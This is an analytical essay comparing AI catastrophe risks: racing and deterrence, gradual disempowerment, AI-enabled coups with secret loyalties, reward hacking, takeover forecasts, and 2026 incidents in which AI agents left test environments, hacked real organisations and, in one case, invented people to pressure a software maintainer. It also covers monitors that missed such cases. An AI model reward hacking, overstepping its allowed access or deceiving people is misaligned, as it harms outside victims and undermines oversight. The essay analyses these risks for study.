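Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued instead in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that governments could deter each other from seeking control of the world through AI by threatening to sabotage any project that came close. They called this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A government would start with spying and covert interference, then move to cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and bomb the data centres only if those failed. If every government expected its own bid to fail, none would have much reason to try.

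Critics doubt that the threat would be clear enough to work. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI improves in small steps, and much of the improvement comes from software that satellites can't see. One government might see a large training run as ordinary research while its rival sees it as the start of a bid for dominance. A stricter limit, such as a cap on computing power, would be easier to check but would also cover many harmless projects.

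The sabotage might also fail. Rendall and colleagues think it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a major AI programme. If spies had a 50% chance of discovering a dangerous project in time and sabotage then had a 50% chance of stopping it, three projects in four would succeed. A government that believed those odds might go ahead, and the threat of sabotage would give it a reason to hide its work or move faster.

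The proposal's other weakness is escalation. Fearon compares states that gain an advantage by striking first to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace but can't trust each other not to shoot first. If sabotage worked best as a surprise, each government might feel pressure to use it before the other did. Bombing data centres in China or the United States would mean attacking a nuclear power. Patell and Guest note that experts disagree widely about preventive conflict, which Hendrycks and colleagues consider likely and Zachary Burdette and colleagues consider unlikely.

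Taiwan's chip factories might look like a less dangerous target because they are outside both the United States and mainland China. Brundage and Werner suggest that if Chinese leaders saw American AI as a threat to Communist Party rule, they might bring forward plans to invade Taiwan or attack critical points in the chip supply. But this would be a poor way to stop an imminent breakthrough, because American companies would still have the chips already in their data centres. An attack would make more sense for a government that expected the American lead to grow over several years.

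### Do chips matter to China's decision?

The Council on Foreign Relations' article on Taiwan argues that the AI race has changed the island's importance for the United States more than for China, whose claim to it is much older than modern AI. Chinese regulators are considering a proposal to stop companies such as Huawei and Alibaba from having advanced chips made abroad, including at TSMC. This is some evidence against the idea that China plans to invade Taiwan to obtain those chips.

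The proposal is good evidence against the idea that China wants to capture TSMC, but it doesn't show that chips have no influence. A government that has stopped relying on Taiwan's factories also has less reason to protect them. Rendall and colleagues think an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to become a war, and this could happen even if the crisis began over an election.

Chips are more likely to affect whether the United States goes to war over Taiwan than whether China does. American companies depend on Taiwan more each year, and Goldstein's argument against defending the factories would be easier to accept if the United States got most of its chips from Arizona. AI rivalry may therefore have less effect on whether China attacks Taiwan than on whether an attack becomes a war between nuclear powers.

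## How strong is the case for structural risks?

Structural arguments explain well why people might take risks they would rather avoid, but they are much weaker as forecasts. Theory and a little evidence support the claim that competition pushes developers to cut back on safety. The claim that people could gradually lose influence over their own institutions rests mainly on historical analogy. A small group using AI to seize power is easier to picture, but the group would need AI good enough to replace soldiers and officials.

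### Racing to build AI first

People who want their country to build the most powerful AI first often see the choice as a prisoner's dilemma. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out this view before arguing against it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that matches the most competent humans at every kind of thinking. In the table, higher numbers are better and A's payoff comes first.

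| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (2 rather than 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think these payoffs are wrong. They reduce the payoff when both countries race from 2 to 1, because a race makes a catastrophe more likely for the winner too. They also reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because they doubt that the winner could dominate everyone else when rivals might steal the model or sabotage the project. A country then gains nothing by racing if its rival holds back, but still does better by racing if its rival races (1 instead of 0). Each country's best choice therefore depends on whether it trusts the other to hold back. The payoffs only rank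 the outcomes, so the argument depends on how much one thinks a winner would gain.

The table treats racing as all or nothing, whereas *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n competing teams that each choose a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ. The team with the highest c − s builds the first AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

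Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team gives up a small amount of safety, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and beating a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the loss:

(ε/μ) × s × e = ε/n, so s = μ/(e × n)

chance of disaster = 1 − μ/(e × n)

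If μ is larger than e × n, the teams take full precautions. The paper has similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, meaning that capability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all of them |
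|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

More enmity raises the risk here, and more teams usually do too. More surprisingly, so does information about rivals' capabilities. When everyone knows who is ahead, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the level of enmity, so at full enmity (a level of 1) a leader that is 0.2 ahead takes only a fifth of the possible precautions. Adding teams can reduce the risk in one case, when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because a larger field makes it more likely that the winner is good enough not to need shortcuts.

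AI companies publish test scores for their released models, so the last column is probably closest to today's conditions. The percentages are not forecasts, because the model leaves out regulators and second chances and assumes that every cut in safety increases speed. Competition can also reward safety, as when car makers advertise it. The model fits best when most of the harm would fall on people outside the race, who cannot take their business elsewhere.

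In later models, competitors can change course. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up. That call prompted *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), which describes a strategy in which the leading firm gets a certain distance ahead of safety research, then pauses until the research or its rival catches up. But a race can sustain itself even when safety research advances almost as fast as AI possibly could, so faster research might not end it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead two countries to agree to a moratorium. In its model, a country still benefits if its rival wins safely, and the less a country would lose by coming second, the less reason it has to take extra risks.

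Real people seem to react to their rivals. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants race in pairs. A safe choice moved a player forward one step. An unsafe choice moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately, but added to their risk of a setback if they won or tied. The researchers expected safer play when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%, but found no difference. Players' general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices either. Further analysis suggested that people played less safely when they were behind and after their rival had played unsafely.

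This is weaker evidence than the title implies, because the researchers found the pattern only after their main predictions had failed. Unsafe players also endangered only themselves, so the experiment tests whether people take risks to avoid losing, not whether they would endanger everyone else.

The clearest evidence from industry would be a company that shortened its safety tests because a rival was about to release a model, and lengthened them again when the pressure eased. Known cases are more ambiguous. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite reports that OpenAI broke a promise to give 20% of its computing power to a team, disbanded in 2024, that was working on how to control far more capable AI. Competition may explain this, but so may a change of plan or a disagreement among managers. The link to competition is clearer for Uber's disabled emergency brake, but the danger there was much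 smaller.

Whether countries are racing is also debatable. In 2025, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that they were not, because governments invested little in the most advanced AI, researchers moved between countries and many leading models were open-weight. But the US government had by then put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI plan, and it has since tightened some export controls. Amodei's proposal that everyone slow down does not settle the matter, because a company that feels trapped in a race would be expected to propose this under the payoffs in the first table.

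### Losing influence gradually

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how people could lose control gradually, even without a sudden leap in AI or an AI that seeks power. People influence institutions by voting and choosing what to buy, but institutions also serve people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The paper argues that people underestimate how much this need matters because no society has ever been without it.

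Firms make what people want because people earn money to spend. In the US, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP and labour income about 60%. If AI could do most work better and more cheaply, firms that kept people in charge would lose business to firms that did not. Workers would also have less reason to learn skills that AI might soon take over, which would speed up the change. Without redistribution, most people's share of total income would shrink, and so would their influence over what the economy produces, though they might still be richer than today. In a worse case, AI businesses would outbid people for land and energy until some could not afford necessities.

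Culture has had a similar safeguard, because ideas needed living people to spread them. A belief that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI can now write and recommend material and talk to people directly, so a harmful ideology could spread even if it ruined its believers. It could also develop faster than societies learn to resist it. Kulveit and colleagues give a small early example in "Sydney", the volatile and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and models from other companies would imitate it after a few lines of prompting.

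Governments depend on people to pay taxes and to carry out orders, which they can refuse to do. That dependence gave rulers a reason to educate the population and extend political rights. "Rentier states", which live mainly on income such as oil revenue, have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies instead of workers might come to resemble a rentier state, and automated police and soldiers would make it need the public's cooperation even less.

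*Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue for taxing AI before governments lose interest in their citizens' welfare. It claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on public jobs and subsidies. They better fit the milder scenario, in which people live comfortably but have little say. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one, so this kind of income alone does not determine the outcome.

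Kulveit and colleagues argue that if the state tried to correct the economy, for example by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income, citizens would depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies could meanwhile use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion.

The paper suggests checking whether this is happening by tracking AI's share of GDP, how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how much popular culture it creates. Researchers could also measure how complicated laws have become and how much courts and security services rely on AI. When the paper appeared, labour's share of US GDP had been stable for more than a century, so the main economic step had not visibly begun.

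Even a sharp rise in these measures would be hard to interpret, because a company that lets AI choose its suppliers may still be under human control. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) looks for signs of disempowerment in real conversations with language models, but distinguishes this from more permanent, structural disempowerment. Someone who lets a chatbot make decisions can usually stop. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a stricter test, under which people are permanently disempowered only if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to regain it. It may be impossible to confirm that they have no way to regain it until it is too late to prevent the loss.

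### Would people notice and object?

Tom Davidson, a researcher who takes AI-related power grabs very seriously, is sceptical of this argument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if wages disappeared, some people would still own the companies and the AI systems, and governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. Consumers would still decide which culture made money. Davidson accepts that most people might lose influence, but asks how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose theirs too. With truthful AI advisers, they could see the problem coming, and they would be few enough to reach an agreement.

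Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the story involve either misaligned AI or power passing to a small elite. Davidson thinks that if developers had learned to make AI do what people intend, everyone being disempowered would be about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Davidson also thinks the process would be slow enough for people to deal with as it emerged, when they would understand it better and have more capable AI to help.

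The argument about ownership is strong, but legal ownership doesn't guarantee control. British tax officials collect revenue in the king's name, and the king has almost no say in how the government spends it. People without wages would also depend more on the state to protect their property, because they couldn't turn to paid work if they lost their savings. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, not through a process nobody noticed.

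A slow problem may still be hard to correct. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) points out that humanity could lose control through a long series of decisions to delegate, many of them sensible in isolation. Opponents might then have no single decision to fight. Waiting also works only if voters, workers and officials still have enough power to act once the harm is obvious. Davidson's advice is therefore reasonable for changes that a later government could reverse, but risky for others, such as automating the army.

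Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios of this kind include feedback that makes things worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline, so society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. In reality, people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. This is a good reason to doubt a smooth decline, but Jedlička also thinks the fear of very advanced AI could itself cause major social conflict.

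Davidson also tried to build the strongest case for the theory and found it more convincing than expected. In this version, about 20 leading companies and several rival blocs sell AI that is slightly misaligned but profitable. People who use it freely get ahead and adopt beliefs that justify doing so, while those who see the danger use it less and their share of wealth shrinks. The scenario still depends on moderate misalignment persisting, and AI systems working on the problem might remove it.

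### Seizing power without willing helpers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report for the research organisation Forethought, considers how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. The coup itself is misuse because it is deliberate, but the risk is also structural because institutions first use AI to replace the people who could have refused to take part.

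Such refusals have mattered before. Soldiers have often declined to support coups. In 1973 two senior US officials left office rather than carry out President Nixon's order to dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. A third official obeyed, but the departures helped turn the public against Nixon.

AI could make a coup more likely to succeed by reducing the number of helpers it needs. Suppose, with invented figures, that a coup needs 20 commanders and each has an 80% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all obey is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If AI reduces the number to two, the chance is 64%. Real commanders watch each other, so their decisions are not independent, and plotters often succeed by making victory look inevitable. Even so, a coup that needed fewer of them would be more likely to succeed.

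Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this check. The first is open loyalty. An army rushing to keep up with a rival might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, without deciding which comes first. The second is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could order its systems to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation, and each generation would pass it on until it reached systems used by the army. Researchers have already trained models to hide their goals, but Forethought judged in 2025 that this deception was basic and easy to discover.

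The third is exclusive access to very capable AI. A few officials or executives could use it to hack military systems or secretly design and build weapons. They might not need force, since the same AI could help a president find legal loopholes, monitor opponents and run propaganda. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but coups have been rare in stable democracies, so that record is weak evidence about the risk there.

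The report proposes spreading control so that no individual commands enough military AI to stage a coup. Armed forces would use AI from several developers, which would limit the damage from one compromised system. Outside auditors would get access to the training data and code to check models for secret loyalties. Developers would need security that worked even against their own executives, and could store a digital fingerprint of each finished model to reveal later tampering. They would also share their most capable systems with legislators and oversight bodies.

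Someone powerful enough to attempt a coup might also be able to remove these safeguards. Forethought replies that some of them, such as contract terms between a company and a government, need more than one party's consent to change. Many would-be plotters might also act only if they saw an easy opportunity. This argument is persuasive about opportunists, but less so about a popular leader who has already weakened the courts and the legislature.

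The evidence so far mostly shows that control of AI is concentrated in a few companies and countries. According to Jedlička, seven large American technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. The gap between American and Chinese data centres is another sign of concentration. The US government's suspension of foreigners' access to two Anthropic models also showed that a state can suddenly change who may use a leading system. Strong evidence of the danger would include an army deploying AI that answered to one person, or an audit that found a secret loyalty in a widely used model.

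Structural risks would differ from ordinary politics if AI let a ruler govern without the cooperation of soldiers, officials or workers. AI has not yet made that possible anywhere, so the case depends on how soon it might and whether safeguards would be in place by then. Critics could fairly call the other concerns ordinary politics, because governments have long controlled sensitive technology and large firms have long had political influence.

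### Why the same risks rank both low and high

Gradual loss of control is hard to assess by multiplying an event's likelihood by its death toll because, as Chin notes, it has no single agent and no defining event. If people's influence over important decisions fell by 5% a year, no single year would look like a catastrophe, and a five-year forecast would show a 23% loss. After 30 years, people would have lost 79% of that influence, perhaps without anyone dying.

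Most lists also understate structural causes because they attribute the harm to the events those causes help bring about. If a company skips a safety test to beat a rival and its model then helps someone make a pathogen, most lists count the deaths under biological misuse. A ranking of events can help with planning the response to each one, but it hides the benefit of slowing a race that contributes to several of them.

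Governments may also overlook slow-moving harms. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a future in which visible emergencies keep diverting attention from the slow loss of human influence. This is a scenario rather than a finding, but neglect is a familiar problem for any harm that never becomes urgent.

Critics are partly right that these risks are too vague to forecast. Nobody can score a question about whether humanity has lost control of its future, but narrower questions can be scored, such as the one forecasters answered about how many large countries would become authoritarian. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* suggests another improvement, which is to judge how much influence people have at a given time separately from how likely they are to lose it permanently.

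Researchers who rank structural risks highly usually do so because the loss could be permanent and worldwide. Specialists in the Delphi study ranked power centralisation and competitive dynamics not far below weapons and cyberattacks. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping gradual disempowerment. Limits on AI would have drawbacks, and a country that adopted them alone might fall behind others.

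Kulveit and colleagues quote the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 estimated a 50% chance that humanity would gradually hand control to AI in a way that led to its extinction, most likely between 2030 and 2040. That is hard to reconcile with Davidson's view, even allowing for their different assumptions, and neither figure comes from data. Someone who trusts neither could still fund the measurements that Kulveit and colleagues propose. A steep fall in labour's share of income, or a government that no longer relied on taxing its citizens, would be visible well before anyone could say that the loss of control was permanent.

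## Where do loss of control and AI-enabled cyberattacks rank?

AI-enabled cyberattacks already have many victims, but most of the harm is theft and spying, and few plausible attacks would kill millions. Loss of control has done little damage so far. Its worst case is at least as bad as an engineered pandemic and would be harder to reverse, so there is a strong case for ranking it beside biological misuse, but its probability is much more disputed. Surveys do little to settle the order, partly because the Delphi panel rated cyberattacks and weapons as a single risk.

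### Training for high scores

Developers shape a model's goals through training rather than writing them in directly. The model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and the training process adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Paul Christiano, a researcher who has just joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, helped invent a version of this method in which people's ratings supply the score. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports a warning about it that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton gave in November 2026. This kind of training rewards a model for getting a high score, which is different from rewarding it for helping.

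The difference matters whenever the grader makes mistakes. If a model is scored on whether a program passes a set of tests, it can earn full marks by fixing the program or by tampering with the tests. Researchers call the second approach reward hacking. Better graders catch the crude cases, but people will find it harder to judge work they could not do themselves.

The argument also requires that cheating on tasks leads to ignoring limits in general. Anthropic reported some evidence for this in September 2026. It trained a version of Claude Opus 4.8 to be more willing to reward hack, then gave it a simulated task that it could complete only by attacking an outside company. The model attacked in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The experiment suggests that reward hacking can lead to worse behaviour, but also that ordinary training had not had this effect on the other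 eight models. In real training runs, Anthropic found mild rule-bending in roughly 2% to 4% of episodes. The rate stayed flat or fell during training, whereas it should have risen if training were consistently rewarding rule-bending.

### Christiano's forecast

At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said there was "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his definition of a takeover, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and make the decisions that matter, and anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as one person trying to stop the US military. Christiano thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, though his definition doesn't require it. He put the risk of a takeover at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

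A week later, in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he said the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three without a slowdown. If a takeover requires superintelligence, the full-speed figures imply a more than 30% chance of a takeover within the year if superintelligence arrives in that time (10% ÷ 33%). Much of the disagreement with him is therefore about timing. Someone who accepted the 30% but gave superintelligence only a 3% chance of arriving within a year would put the risk at about 1%.

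Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month were among the events that changed his view. Those results are good evidence that AI is becoming more capable, but they provide no evidence about its goals. Christiano thinks no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligent system.

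He speaks as a private citizen, and his forecast is a personal judgement that isn't based on past cases. It is far higher than the 1% that LEAP's median expert gave for an AI-related catastrophe by 2030, assuming rapid progress, partly because LEAP counted only disasters that kill a tenth of humanity. Anthropic's own risk report in August 2026 rated the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low", but it covered only the period up to mid-July, before most of that summer's incidents came to light.

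### Break-ins during security tests

Companies test a model's hacking skills by asking it to find a hidden piece of data on a practice network. In 2026, models taking such tests broke into real organisations.

In July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had got into its systems. OpenAI identified the intruders as its GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, which had left a closed test environment while trying to solve an internal challenge. The intrusion involved about 17,600 actions over four and a half days, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not realise what had happened until Hugging Face disclosed it.

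Anthropic then searched its own records and eventually found four incidents, each involving a different Claude model. The models had been told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used a stolen credential to enter a security company's database. Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. An internal research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it recognised that the accounts were real. The fourth incident involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Meta later disclosed a similar attack, which it blamed on the same contractor. Willison (2026) records that Google's Gemini hacked three companies.

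The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident, in tests where it had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, an agent invented several people to pressure the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

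### What Anthropic did and did not conclude

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that their targets were simulated. In September, the company withdrew that explanation and instead blamed the models' biased reasoning and recklessness. The models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing, and they had kept trying to finish the task even when that could cause harm.

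The best evidence came when researchers replayed the Mythos 5 run with altered information. Stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the researchers gave it unambiguous proof that the systems were real.

In all four incidents, a single agent stuck to its assigned task. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment, no coordination with other agents and no wider goal, and it did not conclude that its models wanted power. It regarded the behaviour as a more severe form of known problems. It could not find a single root cause, and its pre-release tests had not predicted the incidents.

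When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The 30% figure is hard to interpret because the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

The reassuring findings do not extend to the British tests, which the September assessment left out. In those tests, the agent tried to deceive real people, and later agents used accounts and materials that an earlier one had left for them. AISI's follow-up study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), found that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models. Progress is also uneven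 across the industry. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's newer model took unsanctioned actions more often than two of its predecessors.

### Mistakes by people?

Sceptics blame the people who ran the tests. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026), Aviv Nahum, who runs the security firm Above Security, called the incidents "preventable security mistakes", not "autonomous rebellion". The testers had asked the models to hack and switched off some safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, and that Anthropic said its normal safeguards would have blocked the attacks. AISI had not told its agents what they must not do online, and had set up some tasks so badly that the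 tasks appeared to have no legitimate solution.

The incidents were also rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious, although few of those transcripts would have given a model the same incentive to misbehave. Out-Law reports that some commentators suspected a publicity stunt, but that is hard to believe because Hugging Face and a government institute discovered two of the incidents.

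The sceptics are right that nothing here shows an AI system seeking power, but human error explains how the models reached real systems better than it explains what they did there. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, and some of AISI's agents misbehaved even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The argument about training predicts systems that pursue a result at other people's expense, which is close to what happened, and it does not depend on AI systems rebelling.

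A takeover would also require goals that outlast a single task, and the incidents provide no evidence that AI agents have such goals. IST rated the incidents Level 2 on a scale that goes up to Level 5, where control has fundamentally broken down. They are strong evidence that AI agents can cause serious accidents, but much weaker evidence that a takeover is near.

### How criminals and spies use AI

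*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67% had used Claude to develop malware. Only 6.5% had used it to spread from one compromised computer to others on the same network (lateral movement). Most attackers therefore used AI to prepare an attack and used it less once they were inside a network.

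The researchers rated 33% of accounts as medium risk or higher in the first half of the year and 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the increase. The rating measures how worrying an account is, not how much damage it did, so an account can score highly without any known victim. Because the researchers chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, the study can't be used to estimate how common AI-enabled attacks are or what they cost.

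An attacker's technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the risk score, in sharp contrast to the laboratory trial in biology. Novices in that trial still had to do the physical work themselves, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack. The highest-scoring account belonged to the group behind an espionage campaign that, according to Smith (2025), Anthropic called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. The group used no more techniques than dozens of medium-risk accounts, but it had built software that let Claude link those techniques together and carry out most of the operation.

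By September 2026, Anthropic was reporting that criminals and individuals had adopted the same approach. A group it links to Russian intelligence targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. In a separate intrusion in North Africa, the same group stole over 300,000 national identity records. Criminals took more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider and gained access to an airline's records on tens of millions of passengers. They also broke into another software company and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

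A heading in The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* sums up these cases as "Cheaper attacks, not new ones". That is fair, but none of the cyber cases involved Anthropic's most capable models, so attackers may soon be able to do more than these cases suggest. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra have beaten the hardest simulated network AISI has built.

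### Could a cyberattack kill millions?

Cheaper attacks can add up to enormous financial losses without being catastrophic in any other way. If LEAP's forecasts are right, cumulative reported cybercrime losses will pass the Delphi study's $100 billion threshold within a few years, even if hospitals, banks and power grids keep working.

To kill people on a large scale, a cyberattack would have to disable many essential systems at once and keep them from recovering. A few hours without electricity kills few people, but weeks without power, clean water and medical supplies across a large country could kill a great many. None of Anthropic's published cases came close to that. In the nearest one, criminals who broke into an energy company claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes.

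An attack could reach many systems at once through a worm, a program that spreads by itself. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who points out that some AI agents in separate test environments had left each other instructions that changed what the recipients did. Personal AI agents that read email and shared documents could spread harmful instructions in a similar way. This is plausible but not a forecast, and such a worm would still have to reach equipment that people's lives depend on.

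Cyberattacks might do more harm by enabling another catastrophe than they do directly. Christiano says that "extremely unsophisticated actors" recently got inside systems at OpenAI and Anthropic. A thief who copied a frontier model could run it without the developer's safeguards. If someone then used the copy to make a pathogen, any resulting deaths would count under biological misuse.

### A comparison with biological misuse

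| | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm so far | Frequent theft, spying and extortion | A few break-ins during tests | No AI-assisted epidemic |
| Worst case | Long failure of essential services | Extinction, or permanent rule by AI | A pandemic that kills hundreds of millions |
| Reversibility | Usually good, except for stolen data | Good for a contained agent, none after a takeover | Slow, and only after many deaths |
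| Benefit of the same AI to defenders | Large and fast, but attackers gain too | Uncertain, because the defenders' AI may share the fault | Real, but slowed by physical production |

AI-enabled cyberattacks have caused by far the most observed harm of the three risks, which makes them the easiest to study and insure against. The lack of observed harm from the other two is weak reassurance, because rare extreme events can account for most of the expected deaths.

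Loss of control can rank highly even if it is unlikely, because its worst case is so large. Righetti estimated 14,000 expected deaths a year from lone biological attackers with AI. A takeover that killed 800 million people would match that at a probability of 0.00175% a year, or about one in 57,000. At the top of Righetti's range, 305,000 deaths a year, the matching probability would be about one in 2,600. Christiano's 10% is still hundreds of times higher. Someone who ranks loss of control below biology on expected deaths must therefore think a deadly takeover extremely unlikely, include a lot of biological risk from states and large groups, or refuse to use such uncertain probabilities.

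The three risks also leave different amounts of time to respond. AISI stopped its tests within about an hour of raising the alarm, and the victim of a cyberattack can usually rebuild its systems from backups. An epidemic keeps spreading after the attacker has gone, but immunity and vaccines eventually bring it under control. Loss of control is easy to reverse while people can still switch the system off, but a takeover, by Christiano's definition, begins when they no longer can.

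Defenders have the clearest advantage in computer security, where one company can fix a flaw and send the update to millions of machines within hours. Hugging Face relied heavily on its own AI to detect OpenAI's models. Schneier on Security's *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) argues that the US government should not ban models with strong hacking skills, because American defenders might then turn to Chinese ones. But the Russian group used AI to revise its tools whenever security products recognised them, and old equipment in hospitals and power stations can go years without an update. In biology, AI may help scientists design a vaccine quickly, but factories still have to make it and health workers have to deliver it.

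Defence against loss of control depends partly on using AI to watch other AI. Anthropic found that its new live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably caught this kind of behaviour. But another new monitor, which reviews a model's work afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 case. Christiano's main hope is that AI systems will work out how to control their more capable successors. That would help only if the systems doing the work were trustworthy, which people may no longer be able to check.

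## Does reducing one risk make another worse?

Reducing one risk can often make another worse. Keeping powerful AI away from terrorists also keeps it away from most other people, and a government with enough control over AI to prevent an accident might use that control to stay in power. A ranked list hides these conflicts because it implies that each risk can be reduced separately. A few measures largely avoid the conflicts, but they aren't necessarily the best use of money.

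### Four strategies compared

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) rate four ways of handling advanced AI against four kinds of catastrophe. They wrote the paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants the world to halt frontier AI development.

| Strategy | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
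| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Mutual sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

Countries in a halt would agree to stop frontier AI development, possibly for decades, until they were confident they could continue safely. The US government in a national project would race to build advanced AI and take control of AI development worldwide. Light regulation is roughly today's arrangement. Mutual sabotage resembles the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed. Bad lock-in means harmful conditions become permanent, as under a stable global dictatorship.

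On these ratings, a halt does at least as well as every alternative on all four risks, so choosing it doesn't require ranking them. Mutual sabotage likewise does at least as well as a national project on all four. The ranking matters once light regulation is an option. Someone who fears misuse most would prefer a national project to light regulation, while someone who fears war or dictatorship most would prefer light regulation.

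The halt looks this good partly because the ratings leave out how hard it would be to achieve, which Barnett and Scher list separately as a drawback. A treaty that careful countries obeyed and a reckless one secretly broke could be worse than no treaty. Amodei's January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, similarly objected that authoritarian states would keep going if democracies stopped, though he has since called for a slowdown. The ratings also aren't based on numerical estimates, so a "high" risk of war need not be as likely as a "high" risk of losing control.

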